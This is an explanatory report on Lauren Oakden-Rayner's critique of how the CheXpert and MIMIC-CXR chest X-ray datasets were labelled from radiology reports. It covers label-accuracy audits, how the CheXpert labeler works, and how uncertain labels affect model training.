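# Lauren Oakden-Rayner's 2019 review of the CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR chest X-ray datasets

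## The two X-ray releases and the earlier dataset they were measured against

CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR are two public collections of chest X-rays that researchers use to train and test software for reading such images. Stanford University released CheXpert in early 2019, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released MIMIC-CXR at about the same time. Together they held almost 600,000 images, over five times as many as ChestX-ray14, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) released in 2017. Every image came with labels marking findings such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart as present or absent.

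Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist and machine-learning researcher in Adelaide, Australia, reviewed both datasets in a blog post. The post was probably titled "Half a million x-rays! First impressions of the Stanford and MIT chest x ..." and published in February 2019, but no copy was available for this report, so its title, date, method and verdict are unconfirmed. The standards used here to judge the two datasets therefore come from Oakden-Rayner's published papers.

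Those papers examine why medical AI systems that do well in laboratory tests can disappoint in hospitals. Oakden-Rayner's doctoral thesis, *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (2021), collects several of them and comments on both releases. According to the thesis, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and ChestX-ray14 all rely on the assumption that radiologists' written reports reflect the content of an image well enough to yield meaningful labels. The thesis treats CheXpert as a partial exception because radiologists labelled a small test set by looking at the images. Oakden-Rayner wrote this almost three years after the releases, so it can't be taken as a first impression.

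### Why the labels come from written reports

A model of this kind takes in an image and outputs a score for each finding. During training, a program compares the scores with the image's labels and adjusts the model to reduce the difference, over many thousands of images. The model learns what pneumonia looks like only from these examples, so if the images labelled "pneumonia" mostly show something else, it learns to recognize that instead.

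Good labels are expensive. At a minute per image, one radiologist would need more than 3,700 hours to label CheXpert. Hospitals already have the radiologist's original report for each X-ray, however, and a program can search that text for disease names at almost no cost. A report-derived label is one that software extracts from the report without looking at the image. *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models* (2021) says developers so often train on these labels because expert labels are expensive. For ChestX-ray14, the NIH team's software matched keywords for each disease and identified sentences that ruled a disease out. Stanford wrote a new rule-based program, the CheXpert labeler, for its own reports.

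Developers usually test a model on a part of the same dataset that they have set aside. The reference standard, meaning the answers treated as correct, then consists of report-derived labels too, so a model that has learned the labelling software's mistakes will be marked correct when it repeats them.

### What Stanford and MIT released

CheXpert contains 224,316 images of 65,240 patients, taken at Stanford Hospital's inpatient and outpatient centres between October 2002 and July 2017. Ridley reported in *Stanford launches huge dataset of chest x-rays for AI* that Stanford's Machine Learning Group released the data alongside a competition in which developers could test their models. The labels cover 14 observations. The MIT team also ran Stanford's labeler on its MIMIC-CXR reports, so the two datasets use the same labels and may share labeling errors.

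MIMIC-CXR was the larger of the two releases. PhysioNet, the medical data repository that hosts it, listed 371,920 images from 227,943 imaging studies in its announcement, *New Database Added*, dated 29 January 2019. A study is the group of images that share one report. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) reported 377,110 images in a later version. According to Health Imaging, the images come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, were taken between 2011 and 2016, and include both frontal and lateral views. CheXpert also has both views, whereas ChestX-ray14 lacks the lateral view, which radiologists often rely on to judge how deep in the chest an abnormality lies.

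The datasets' file formats affect how easily someone can check the labels by eye. Stanford offered CheXpert as a 440 GB download and a smaller 11 GB one. *SHAMSUL* (2023) notes that both have fewer levels of grey than the originals, and that the smaller version shrinks the images to roughly 390 by 320 pixels. PhysioNet distributes MIMIC-CXR in DICOM, the format hospitals use, which can keep the thousands of grey levels that radiologists adjust on screen to see detail in dark or bright areas. A smaller JPG version followed.

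The two datasets also differ in access to the reports. As PhysioNet describes it, MIMIC-CXR combines images, electronic health record data and free-text reports, and is open to users who obtain credentials. Those users can compare a label with the report sentence that produced it. Stanford's 2019 release of CheXpert did not allow this comparison because it included the labels without the reports. For this reason, *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies* evaluated labelling software on MIMIC-CXR reports.

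CheXpert was released with an accompanying paper but no full datasheet. A datasheet answers a standard list of questions about how and why a dataset was created, what it contains and what it is suited for. Garbin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, several of them at Stanford, supplied one two years later in *Structured dataset documentation* (2021).

### The case against ChestX-ray14

Oakden-Rayner had described the problems with the NIH dataset in a blog review of 18 December 2017. *Big data, artificial intelligence, and structured reporting* reproduces a panel from the review of images labelled as atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), with red boxes around the wrong labels and orange boxes around the doubtful ones. The review also questioned what the labels meant. HackerNoon's *Will the computer see you now?* discussed one example, the label "pneumonia", which might refer to an appearance on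 the X-ray or to a clinical diagnosis that a doctor also bases on fever, cough and blood tests.

Oakden-Rayner tested the claim that neural networks tolerate a good deal of label error by training a simple model to find airspace opacities, the white patches that appear when fluid or pus fills part of the lung. The model reached a respectable-looking AUC of about 0.7 (the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one), but the images it sorted as "opacity" contained almost no opacities, and those it sorted as "no opacity" included large groups of severely abnormal lungs. The 2021 thesis explains that networks generally cope with random errors but suffer much more from errors that depend on the label or on the content of the image. Adding more images with the same systematic errors would therefore not help.

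Oakden-Rayner published the measurements in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019). *Academic Radiology* received the manuscript on 16 January 2019, 13 days before MIMIC-CXR was announced, and AuntMinnie's *Study* reported its online publication that November. Oakden-Rayner therefore probably didn't set the paper's standards with the new datasets in mind, though the text was revised in October.

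Oakden-Rayner examined 700 images from ChestX-ray14 and 714 from MURA, a Stanford collection of X-rays of the arm, hand and shoulder. Some ChestX-ray14 labels are so rare that a random sample of 700 would have contained only about three hernias, and some, such as "consolidation", "infiltration" and "pneumonia", are hard to tell apart on an image. So she drew 50 images for each label and checked only whether each image showed the finding it was labelled with. (The total in the methods section is 700, but the 15 groups of 50 in the results would make 750.) This measured the positive predictive value, the share of images labelled with a finding that actually show it.

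Oakden-Rayner used two rules to judge the labels. The permissive rule accepted a label if the image could plausibly show the finding, even faintly. The clinical rule was closer to what a radiologist would report in practice. The last column below gives the NIH team's published figures for its text-mining software.

| Label | Permissive rule | Clinical rule | NIH team's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernia | 94% | 78% | – |
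| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Pleural thickening | 84% | 52% | – |
| Consolidation | 80% | 66% | – |
| Atelectasis | 80% | 50% | 99% |
| Nodule | 76% | 64% | 96% |
| Oedema | 76% | 40% | – |
| Normal | 76% | 62% | 87% |
| Pleural effusion | 74% | 70% | 93% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 70% | 52% | 100% |
| Infiltration | 66% | 36% | 74% |
| Mass | 64% | 46% | 75% |
| Pneumonia | 60% | 50% | 66% |
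| Fibrosis | 46% | 26% | – |
| Emphysema | 14% | 10% | – |

Even under the generous rule, eight of the nine labels with a published figure scored below it, six of them by between 10 and 30 percentage points. Pneumothorax matched its figure, but that result overstates the label's accuracy, because most of those images showed a chest drain and often no visible collapse. With 50 images per label, a value of 70% has a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way, so the ranking of labels in the middle of the table is unreliable. The drop for cardiomegaly, from 100% to 70%, is too large to be due to chance.

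Oakden-Rayner found that 86% of the images labelled "emphysema" showed subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin, often after an injury or an operation. The word "emphysema" normally refers to an unrelated lung disease in which the air sacs break down. The labelling software had evidently matched the keyword without distinguishing the two meanings. A model trained on that label would learn to detect air in the soft tissue of the chest wall, and a test set labelled by the same software would count those detections as correct.

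Better software could fix an error like that, but Oakden-Rayner's larger argument concerns errors that no software could fix, because the findings are missing from the reports themselves. A radiologist who writes only "no change compared to previous" may be looking at an enlarged heart, a drain and fluid around the lung. Others omit a finding because it has no bearing on the referring doctor's question. Oakden-Rayner argues that information must be lost between image and report, because the NIH team had shown that its labels matched the reports, yet the table shows that they matched the images poorly. This is persuasive but not conclusive, because the NIH team had tested its software on reports from a different public collection, Open-i. Some of the gap may exist because the software did worse on the NIH's own reports, as the emphysema label shows it sometimes did.

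Oakden-Rayner acknowledges other weaknesses in the paper. One radiologist did all the reading, and radiologists disagree with one another. The NIH had reduced its images from several thousand grey levels to 255, which often turned the heart plain white and hid anything behind it. CheXpert's grey levels are also reduced, so anyone rechecking its images would have a similar problem. The original radiologists also knew things about their patients that the images do not show, such as a fever that makes pneumonia more likely. Oakden-Rayner answers that a model receives only the image, so a label that depends on the fever is not useful for training it. Positive predictive value also cannot detect findings that the labels missed. "Hernia" ranks highest in the table, but Oakden-Rayner came across many images of hernias without the label.

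The 112,120 images in ChestX-ray14 are also much less varied than a reader might expect, because many are repeat X-rays of the same patients. About 43% of the patients had more than one X-ray, and they account for 84% of the images. Many of them were probably in intensive care and had a nearly identical X-ray taken every day.

MURA's labels, by contrast, came directly from Stanford's radiologists rather than from text. The radiologists marked each study "normal" or "abnormal" as they read it. Sensitivity, the share of images with a finding that are correctly marked as having it, was 92% for fractures but only 60% for degenerative joint disease. Members of the Stanford team told Oakden-Rayner privately that many of the radiologists had taken "normal" to mean normal for the patient's age. Expert labelling was not enough, because nobody had written down the rule the radiologists were to follow.

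### What a better release would contain

Oakden-Rayner concluded that documentation was the biggest limitation of both datasets, ahead of label quality. A user who knows that MURA's labels are poor on arthritis can work around the problem. But the NIH told users that its labels were "expected to have accuracy >90%". The MURA team had examined 100 abnormal studies and listed joint disease among the findings, which suggested that the labels covered it. Checking the studies marked normal would probably have shown how much joint disease the labels missed. Many users are engineers with no radiologist to ask, and they may have no reason to suspect a problem.

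The paper therefore recommends that the team releasing a dataset have an expert look at a sample of images from every label, and publish the results along with the labelling rules and any medically important subgroups. It also recommends a separate test set that experts have labelled by eye. This would not repair the training labels, but it would stop a model from passing its test by reproducing their errors. An independent team had already made such a set for ChestX-ray14, without releasing it. Against the new readings, the original labels had an F1 score of 0.288, where radiologists scored between 0.35 and 0.44. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many findings are caught with how many of the marks are right.)

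Oakden-Rayner takes seriously the concern that such demands could discourage teams from releasing data, but replies that checking a few hundred images is little work compared with assembling a hundred thousand, and that the releasing team needs to do it only once, using the doctors and inside knowledge it already has.

Stanford and MIT had over a year to absorb the blog review of ChestX-ray14 before releasing CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. The software that labelled their images still works only from text, so one question is whether the labels match what the images show. Another is whether each label has a clear meaning that would matter to a doctor treating the patient. It also matters whether the reference standard comes from people who looked at the X-rays or from the same software that labelled the training images, and whether users with no radiologist to consult could learn from the documentation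 where the labels are likely to be wrong.

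## How radiology reports became labels, and how accurate the labels are

Labels in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR can be wrong for the same two reasons as those in ChestX-ray14. The radiologist may leave a finding out of the report, or the software may misread the report. Stanford's new program addressed only the misreadings.

Garbin and colleagues cite Oakden-Rayner's 2019 post only when they warn that about 15% of CheXpert's patients supply half of its images, which may reduce the dataset's effective size. This point concerns repeat patients, not label errors. They list the post under the title given above, with a web address dated 25 February 2019. In *CheXpert* (2019), the paper that introduced the dataset, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues thank Oakden-Rayner for help, so Oakden-Rayner had some contact with the project before the review. The fairest way to judge the labels is to look at the images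 and count how many show what their label names, as Oakden-Rayner did for ChestX-ray14.

### From a report to a label

The CheXpert labeler reads the "Impression" section of a report, where the radiologist summarizes the main findings. It works in three steps, which this invented sentence can illustrate: "Small left pleural effusion, no right pleural effusion, possible mild edema, cannot exclude pneumothorax."

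The program first searches the text for mentions of each observation, using a long list of phrases that several radiologists compiled. The list includes synonyms and abbreviations, so "ptx" counts as pneumothorax. The invented sentence contains two mentions of pleural effusion, one of edema and one of pneumothorax.

The program then classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. It first analyses the grammar of the sentence so that a rule can link the word "no" to the finding it negates. It then applies three sets of rules in order. The first set detects expressions of doubt that look like negations, such as "cannot exclude", the second detects plain negations, and the third detects any remaining expressions of doubt. A mention that matches no rule counts as positive.

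| Mention | Wording that triggers a rule | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Left pleural effusion | none | positive |
| Right pleural effusion | "no" | negative |
| Edema | "possible" | uncertain |
| Pneumothorax | "cannot exclude" | uncertain |

Finally, the program combines the mentions into one label per observation. The label is positive if any mention is positive, and uncertain if none is positive but at least one is uncertain. It is negative if every mention is negative, and blank if there are no mentions. The invented report gets a positive label for pleural effusion and uncertain labels for edema and pneumothorax. Cardiomegaly, fracture and most of the other observations stay blank. The effusion label doesn't record that the fluid is on the left, and every image in the study receives it, including any view on which the fluid is hard to see.

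### What changed from NegBio

The NIH team had labelled ChestX-ray14 with NegBio, an open-source tool that detects negation and doubt in radiology reports. Stanford kept NegBio's approach to grammar but replaced its general-purpose programs for finding medical terms, which did poorly on Stanford's reports, with the radiologists' phrase list. Stanford also added rules for the many ways radiologists express negation and doubt, and moved some of the rules for doubt ahead of the rules for negation. Without the new order, "cannot exclude pneumothorax" would match a rule that treats "exclude" as a negation, and the report would be labelled negative for pneumothorax even though the radiologist had not ruled it out.

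The MIT team ran both tools on its own reports. It used the impression section where there was one (83% of reports) and otherwise the findings section or the last section of the report (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019, *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*). According to the team's published counts, the tools disagreed on at most 1.1% of all studies for 12 of the 14 observations. The highest figure was 2.6%, for cardiomegaly, but that count (5,924) is identical to the count of uncertain cardiomegaly labels, so one of the two may be a copying error.

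These percentages are low partly because most reports don't mention a given finding. The tools disagreed on about 15% of the reports that mentioned a fracture and about 7% of those that mentioned consolidation. Agreement is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the MIT team ran NegBio with Stanford's phrase list, so both tools missed any phrase that wasn't on it.

### The test against 1,000 reports

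Irvin and colleagues tested the labeler on 1,000 reports from 1,000 patients, none of whom had contributed reports to its development. Two radiologists labeled each report separately and settled their disagreements by discussion. The team calculated F1 scores for detecting that a report mentions an observation, recognizing a negation, and recognizing doubt. It also ran the NIH's method on the same reports for the seven findings both tools covered. In the table, the NIH score follows the slash.

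| Observation | Mention | Negation | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1.000 / 0.993 | 0.977 / 0.971 | 0.762 / 0.167 |
| Atelectasis | 0.998 / 0.976 | 0.833 / 0.526 | 0.936 / 0.661 |
| Pneumonia | 0.992 / 0.660 | 0.750 / 0.703 | 0.817 / 0.250 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.973 / 0.647 | 0.909 / 0.000 | 0.727 / 0.211 |
| Lung opacity | 0.966 | 0.914 | 0.286 |
| Pleural Other | 0.850 | 1.000 | 0.769 |
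| No Finding | 0.769 | – | – |
| Average of all observations | 0.948 | 0.899 | 0.770 |

The labeler detected every mention of pneumothorax with no false positives. Its lowest score for detecting mentions was on "No Finding", and its lowest for detecting uncertainty was on lung opacity. It beat the NIH's method on every finding and every task, by a wide margin on cardiomegaly and pneumonia. None of the three scores directly measures the accuracy of the positive labels. The score for mentions, for example, counts the labeler as correct when it spots the word "pneumonia" in "no pneumonia".

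The comparison also favoured Stanford's tool, because the team had written its phrases and rules for Stanford's reports. Johnson and colleagues tested both tools on 687 MIMIC-CXR reports from Boston, which a radiologist who had worked on CheXpert had labelled by hand. Mentions of pneumothorax (0.970) and pleural effusion (0.973) were still easy to detect. The CheXpert labeler's score for recognizing doubt about pneumonia fell from 0.817 at Stanford to 0.473, while NegBio, now using Stanford's phrase list, scored 0.507. NegBio was better at recognizing doubt for seven of the ten findings. Most of these had fewer than 20 uncertain cases, so the ranking of the tools is unreliable, but there is no sign that Stanford's extra rules for doubt helped on another hospital's reports.

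In both tests the radiologists read only text. A high F1 score therefore means that the labels matched the report, and even a perfect labeler would reproduce every omission in it.

### What reports leave out and what they add

Olatunji, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports*, directly compared labels made from reports with labels made from images. They used 1,000 chest X-ray studies, most with at least one abnormality in the report. One group of radiologists saw and labelled only the images, and another only the reports.

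The group reading images and the group reading reports disagreed on whether the study was abnormal in 433 cases. In 239 of these the report seemed normal but the image did not, and in the other 194 the image seemed normal but the report did not. The image readers found 121 enlarged hearts. The report readers found 37, of which only about 13 were among the 121, so reports had a sensitivity of 11% and an F1 score of 0.17 when measured against the images. Reports also mentioned fewer than half of the medical devices and foreign bodies visible on the images. However, they mentioned consolidation in 257 studies, while the image readers saw it in only 143.

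Two radiologists then reviewed some of the disagreements and found that most arose because the reporting radiologist had covered only what mattered to the referring doctor's question. Reports often omitted unchanged findings, devices already in place and age-related wear in the spine. This supports Oakden-Rayner's argument that information is lost between image and report. The figures probably overstate the loss, though, because Olatunji and colleagues chose difficult studies and even two radiologists reading the same images would disagree on some of them. None of the studies came from CheXpert or MIMIC-CXR.

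Radiologists also report findings they infer partly from the patient's history. Irvin and colleagues kept the ambiguous label "pneumonia" for images that suggest infection. But a radiologist may write "pneumonia" about a faint white patch in a patient with a fever, and "atelectasis" about the same patch in a patient recovering from surgery. The model would then receive different labels for nearly identical images. In one MIMIC-CXR report, the radiologist attributed bulky contours in the middle of the chest to the patient's known lymphoma. The CheXpert labeler marked the study positive for a lung lesion, although the report placed the abnormality outside the lungs and described them as clear of consolidation.

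### Blank labels and "No Finding"

Most labels in CheXpert are blank. For cardiomegaly, Garbin and colleagues count 27,000 positive training images, 8,087 uncertain, 11,116 negative and 177,211 blank. For atelectasis, there are only 1,328 negative images and 154,971 blank ones. Radiologists rarely write that a finding is absent unless someone has asked about it.

A blank label therefore means only that the impression did not mention the finding. The finding may be absent, or the radiologist may have thought it unimportant or described it in the findings section, which the labeler did not read. Irvin and colleagues counted both blank and negative labels as "negative" when they reported how common each finding was, and their training labels had only three values: positive, negative and uncertain. For atelectasis, fewer than 1% of these "negatives" came from a report that ruled the finding out.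 If the radiologists who wrote these reports mentioned enlarged hearts as rarely as those in the study by Olatunji and colleagues, many of the hearts labeled "negative" are enlarged.

The labeler assigns "No Finding" whenever the impression contains no positive or uncertain mention of any disease on its list, so an X-ray with this label isn't necessarily normal. (The list is longer than the set of 14 labels, and an image with a pacemaker or a tube can still get the label.) For example, an impression consisting only of "no change compared to previous" gets a "No Finding" label even if the previous X-ray showed an enlarged heart. Johnson and colleagues give "No evidence of acute cardiopulmonary process" as an example of a report with this label, but a patient with that report could still have a long-standing disease.

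In the Boston test, the labeler assigned "No Finding" to about 68 of the 687 reports, and the radiologist agreed with 26, a positive predictive value of 38%. The MIT team had deliberately picked reports with many different diseases, so the figure for the whole dataset is probably higher. The true figure matters because a third of MIMIC-CXR's studies carry the label, compared with 9% of CheXpert's.

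### Later checks on the labels

Some members of the CheXpert team helped develop a replacement for the labeler, CheXbert, which is based on the language model BERT. According to *Human-Level X-Ray Diagnosis*, a summary of the research, the developers first trained it to reproduce the old labeler's output on 190,000 reports. They then refined it on 1,000 reports labelled by two radiologists, along with reworded copies made by translating reports into German and back. CheXbert reached an F1 score of 0.798 on MIMIC-CXR reports, 0.045 above the CheXpert labeler and 0.007 below a radiologist. That leaves little room for improvement on this measure, which still only shows how well software reads text.

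VisualCheXbert is meant to reduce the mismatch between radiology reports and the X-rays they describe. Its developers trained a language model to predict, from the report alone, what a separate image-reading model had detected on the X-ray. If reports of fluid in the lungs often accompany images of enlarged hearts, the language model can learn to label the heart as enlarged even when the radiologist did not mention it. Garbin and colleagues say this significantly improved agreement with radiologists who labelled the images. But the resulting label is a statistical guess about the individual patient, and it can reproduce the image-reading model's consistent mistakes.

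Other researchers looked for wrong cardiomegaly labels in CheXpert by combining a neural network with a rule specific to the dataset. A radiologist can use the results to decide which images to recheck first, but a flagged image may still be labeled correctly.

In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) checked the labels using the method closest to Oakden-Rayner's. Two radiologists each examined 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, 20 for each of six labels, and said whether they agreed with the label. The table shows the share of labels each radiologist accepted.

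| Label | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| No Finding | 85%, 80% | 85%, 75% |
| Cardiomegaly | 80%, 95% | 50%, 65% |
| Pleural effusion | 55%, 70% | 70%, 65% |
| Pneumonia | 45%, 40% | 35%, 15% |
| Pneumothorax | 30%, 40% | 20%, 40% |
| Lung lesion | 15%, 30% | 30%, 40% |

Overall, the two radiologists accepted 52% and 59% of the MIMIC-CXR labels and about half of the CheXpert labels. Oakden-Rayner had accepted 60% of the pneumonia labels and 90% of the pneumothorax labels in ChestX-ray14 under the permissive rule, so this audit is not evidence that the newer labels match the images better. With 20 images per label, each label's figure has a margin of error of around 20 points either way. The overall figures don't estimate error rates for the full datasets, because rare labels counted as much as common ones. The radiologists disagreed on about a fifth of the images, usually because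 one accepted the label and the other saw nothing wrong or could not make out the finding.

Rafferty and Rajan then checked the reports, which by 2025 were also available for CheXpert. Of the 70 CheXpert images on which at least one radiologist had rejected the label, the report supported the radiologist in 64 cases and the label in five. For MIMIC-CXR, they give 61 and eight out of 71 images, but their categories add up to 74, so these counts are approximate. One study was labeled with pneumonia even though its report concluded "No definite focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia".

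If that is typical, most of the errors come from the software and not from radiologists' omissions. This is hard to reconcile with the labeler's high scores in Stanford's test. It may be partly because negations outnumber positive mentions for some findings. CheXpert has 56,341 negative images for pneumothorax and 19,448 positive ones, so if the labeler misread one negation in 20 as positive, nearly 3,000 of the positive labels, or about 15%, would be wrong. That is still far below the 60% to 80% that the radiologists rejected. Rafferty and Rajan also don't mention uncertain labels when they describe how they mapped the labels, and counting those as positive would produce more errors of this kind. Their design was also better at finding software errors than omissions. Five of the six groups consisted of images with a positive label for a disease, so only the "No Finding" group could expose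 a disease that the report had left out entirely.

### Whether models can learn from these labels anyway

A model can become more accurate than the labels it learned from, so developers can argue that the labels need not be perfect. Stanford's own results provide some evidence for this. Irvin and colleagues compared the labels and their model with radiologists' readings of the images from 500 studies, testing for atelectasis, cardiomegaly, consolidation, edema and pleural effusion. They scored the labels twice, once counting every uncertain label as right and once counting every one as wrong. The model beat the lower score on all five findings, and it matched or beat the higher score on all except atelectasis. The test did not cover pneumonia, pneumothorax or lung lesion, which did worst in the 2025 audit.

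A little algebra explains how this is possible. Suppose that reports name a finding in a fraction *a* of the patients who do not have it and miss it in a fraction *b* of those who do. If *p* is the probability that an image with a certain appearance really shows the finding, the probability that it carries a positive label is

*a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × *p*.

As long as *a* and *b* add up to less than 1, this rises with *p*. A model that learns to predict the label will then still rank the images correctly, even though its scores are wrong as probabilities. The heart figures from Olatunji and colleagues are an extreme case. Radiologists mentioned an enlarged heart in their reports for about 11% of the patients who had one and 3% of those who did not. Given enough images, a model could learn from that difference, but it would output a probability of only about 11% even for an obviously enlarged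 heart.

The argument holds only if *a* and *b* are the same for every image, but radiologists omit findings more often for some images than for others. Suppose they mention an enlarged heart on a patient's first X-ray and write "no change" on the later ones. The later X-rays are more likely to show tubes and wires, because the patient is still in hospital. A model trained on those labels could learn to give a large heart a low score whenever a tube is visible, and so rank the images wrongly. This could happen on many CheXpert images, since about half come from patients with six or more images, and 52% of the training images have a positive label for support devices. A developer would have to read the reports alongside the images to find out whether the omissions follow this pattern, and in 2019 only MIMIC-CXR made that possible.

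## What the uncertainty labels record and how models were trained on them

Radiologists often mention a finding without saying whether it is present. ChestX-ray14's labels have only two values, so they can't record this. CheXpert's uncertain label can, but developers have to decide how to treat it in training. Oakden-Rayner's standard is that a label should have a clear clinical meaning. The uncertain label meets it better than a plain yes or no because it at least marks reports that leave the finding's presence unclear. Its weakness is that it covers several quite different situations.

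### What the label mixes together

According to Irvin and colleagues, the uncertainty label can reflect either a radiologist's doubt about the diagnosis or ambiguity in the report. Their example of ambiguity is "heart size is stable". The radiologist who wrote that may have had no doubt, having compared the heart with an earlier X-ray and seen no change. Anyone looking at the image could judge the heart's size, so only someone who has just the report is uncertain.

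| Wording in the report | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| "may represent mild interstitial pulmonary edema" | whether a visible pattern is edema |
| "findings may represent atelectasis versus consolidation" | which of two explanations is right |
| "minimal cardiac enlargement" | whether a slightly large heart counts as cardiomegaly |
| "stable cardiac contours" | whether the heart was already enlarged |

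Some hedges may express hardly any doubt. Irvin and colleagues suspect that radiologists who write "possible atelectasis" usually mean that atelectasis is the most likely explanation.

CheXpert's data file codes all of these cases as −1, so without the reports, a user in 2019 could not tell a borderline heart from an unchanged one.

### How common uncertain labels are

Uncertain labels in CheXpert's training set are concentrated in a few findings, according to image counts from Garbin and colleagues. The last column gives uncertain labels as a share of all images whose report mentioned the finding.

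| Finding | Positive | Uncertain | Uncertain share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 6,039 | 18,770 | 68% |
| Atelectasis | 33,376 | 33,739 | 49% |
| Consolidation | 14,783 | 27,742 | 39% |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum (wide central chest outline) | 10,798 | 12,403 | 28% |
| Cardiomegaly | 27,000 | 8,087 | 18% |
| Edema | 52,246 | 12,984 | 15% |
| Pleural effusion | 86,187 | 11,628 | 9% |
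| Pneumothorax | 19,448 | 3,145 | 4% |

Uncertain labels outnumber positive ones for the first four findings, and by three to one for pneumonia. An X-ray alone can rarely confirm pneumonia, so a careful radiologist will often only suggest it, whereas a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) usually has a visible edge. Developers can largely ignore uncertain labels for pneumothorax, but for pneumonia, counting them as positive would make them about three quarters of the positive examples.

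### Five ways to train on them

Irvin and colleagues trained the same type of neural network with five ways of handling uncertain labels. In all five, the training penalty for a finding is −log *p* if the label is positive and −log(1 − *p*) if it is negative, where *p* is the model's score for that finding. For a group of images the model cannot distinguish, the average penalty is lowest when *p* equals the share of positive labels in the group.

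We can use this to work out what each option trains the model to predict. Suppose a share *q* of the labels in such a group is positive, *u* is uncertain, and the remaining *n* is negative or blank. The last column of the table uses a group of 100 similar images, with 30 labelled positive, 30 uncertain and 40 negative or blank.

| Option | Treatment of uncertain labels | Ideal score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
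| U-Ignore | leave them out of the penalty | *q* / (*q* + *n*) | 0.43 |
| U-Zeros | count them as negative | *q* | 0.30 |
| U-Ones | count them as positive | *q* + *u* | 0.60 |
| U-SelfTrained | replace them with the predictions of a U-Ignore model, then train again | *q* / (*q* + *n*) | 0.43 |
| U-MultiClass | predict "uncertain" as a third class, then rescale the other two to add up to 1 | *q* / (*q* + *n*) | 0.43 |

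With ideal training, U-Ignore, self-training and the three-class model would therefore produce the same score. Self-training replaces the uncertain labels with the U-Ignore model's own predictions, which doesn't change the ideal score. The three-class model learns to predict when radiologists hedge, but its final score doesn't use that prediction. The three options can still perform differently in practice, because real training is short and imperfect, and a network trained to recognize borderline cases may also learn other useful details.

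Irvin and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out uncertain cases can bias a model if those cases differ from the rest. Borderline hearts are not a random sample of hearts, and a U-Ignore model gets no cardiomegaly label for many of the hearts that are hardest to classify.

The choice also changes how common a disease appears to be. CheXpert has 223,414 training images. If blank labels count as negative, the share of images positive for atelectasis is:

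- 33,376 / 223,414 = 14.9% if uncertain means negative;
- (33,376 + 33,739) / 223,414 = 30.0% if uncertain means positive;
- 33,376 / (223,414 − 33,739) = 17.6% if the developer drops the uncertain cases.

All three calculations use the same images and reports, yet the disease is twice as common in one as in another. Radiologists reading the validation set, a small set for comparing models, found atelectasis on 80 of 234 images, or 34.2%. That is closest to the figure with uncertain labels counted as positive, but it does not show that the uncertain labels are on the right images. The comparison is less clear for consolidation, because the radiologists' 14.1% lies between the 6.6% with uncertain labels counted as negative and the 19.0% with them counted as positive.

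### Which option did best

Irvin and colleagues compared the options on 200 validation studies, which three radiologists had read. The table gives the AUC for each finding.

| Option | Atelectasis | Cardiomegaly | Consolidation | Edema | Pleural effusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Ignore | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.938 | 0.934 | 0.928 |
| U-Zeros | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.931 |
| U-Ones | 0.858 | 0.832 | 0.899 | 0.941 | 0.934 |
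| U-SelfTrained | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.939 | 0.935 | 0.932 |
| U-MultiClass | 0.821 | 0.854 | 0.937 | 0.928 | 0.936 |

For each finding, the team tested only whether the best option beat the worst. The difference was statistically significant for atelectasis, where counting uncertain labels as positive beat counting them as negative (p = 0.03), and for cardiomegaly, where the three-class model beat ignoring uncertain labels (p < 0.01). It was not significant for consolidation, edema or pleural effusion.

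U-Ones, which counts uncertain labels as positive, came first on atelectasis and last on consolidation. Reports very often name the two as alternatives, and the labeler then marks both as uncertain. A plausible explanation is that the radiologists who looked at the images often judged atelectasis present and consolidation absent in such cases, so counting uncertain labels as positive helped with atelectasis and hurt with consolidation.

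Some of the paper's claims go beyond its results. U-Zeros came fourth of five on consolidation, and the team used U-SelfTrained for that finding in its final model, but the paper calls U-Zeros the best option for it. The paper also concludes that ignoring uncertain labels is not an effective approach, although U-Ignore was within 0.01 of the best score on three of the five findings, and the team showed it to be significantly worse than another option only on cardiomegaly. Since U-Ignore and U-MultiClass have the same ideal score, U-MultiClass's advantage on cardiomegaly must come from details of training or from chance.

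The ranking as a whole is doubtful because the validation set has only 33 images with consolidation. If the score for one of them dropped from above all the negative images to the middle of them, the AUC would fall by about 0.5/33, or 0.015, which is more than the 0.007 separating the top four options for consolidation.

The team also used the same 200 studies both to select models and to score them. It trained each model three times, kept the ten saved versions from each run that scored best on those studies, and reported the score of all 30 averaged together. This tends to inflate the scores, and not necessarily by the same amount for every option. For the significance tests, the team compared the best and worst of the five options after seeing the results. Choosing that pair from the ten possible pairs makes a low p-value more likely even when the options are equally good. The team corrected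 for multiple tests but doesn't describe a correction for this choice, so the p-value of 0.03 for atelectasis is weaker evidence than it looks.

For each finding, the team chose the option that did best in these results, then ran only that combination on its separate test set of 500 studies, so it never compared the options on new patients. A developer could reasonably conclude from the original comparison that counting uncertain atelectasis as negative is a poor idea, but not that any one option is best for a given finding.

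### What the choice does to a label's meaning

AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks images, not on what its scores mean, so two models with the same AUC could trigger very different numbers of alarms at the same cut-off. A U-Zeros model estimates how likely a radiologist would be to state that a finding is present, while a U-Ones model estimates how likely the radiologist would be to call it at least possible. A researcher counting confirmed cases needs the U-Zeros estimate, and an emergency department that wants a warning about every possible pneumonia needs something closer to the U-Ones estimate.

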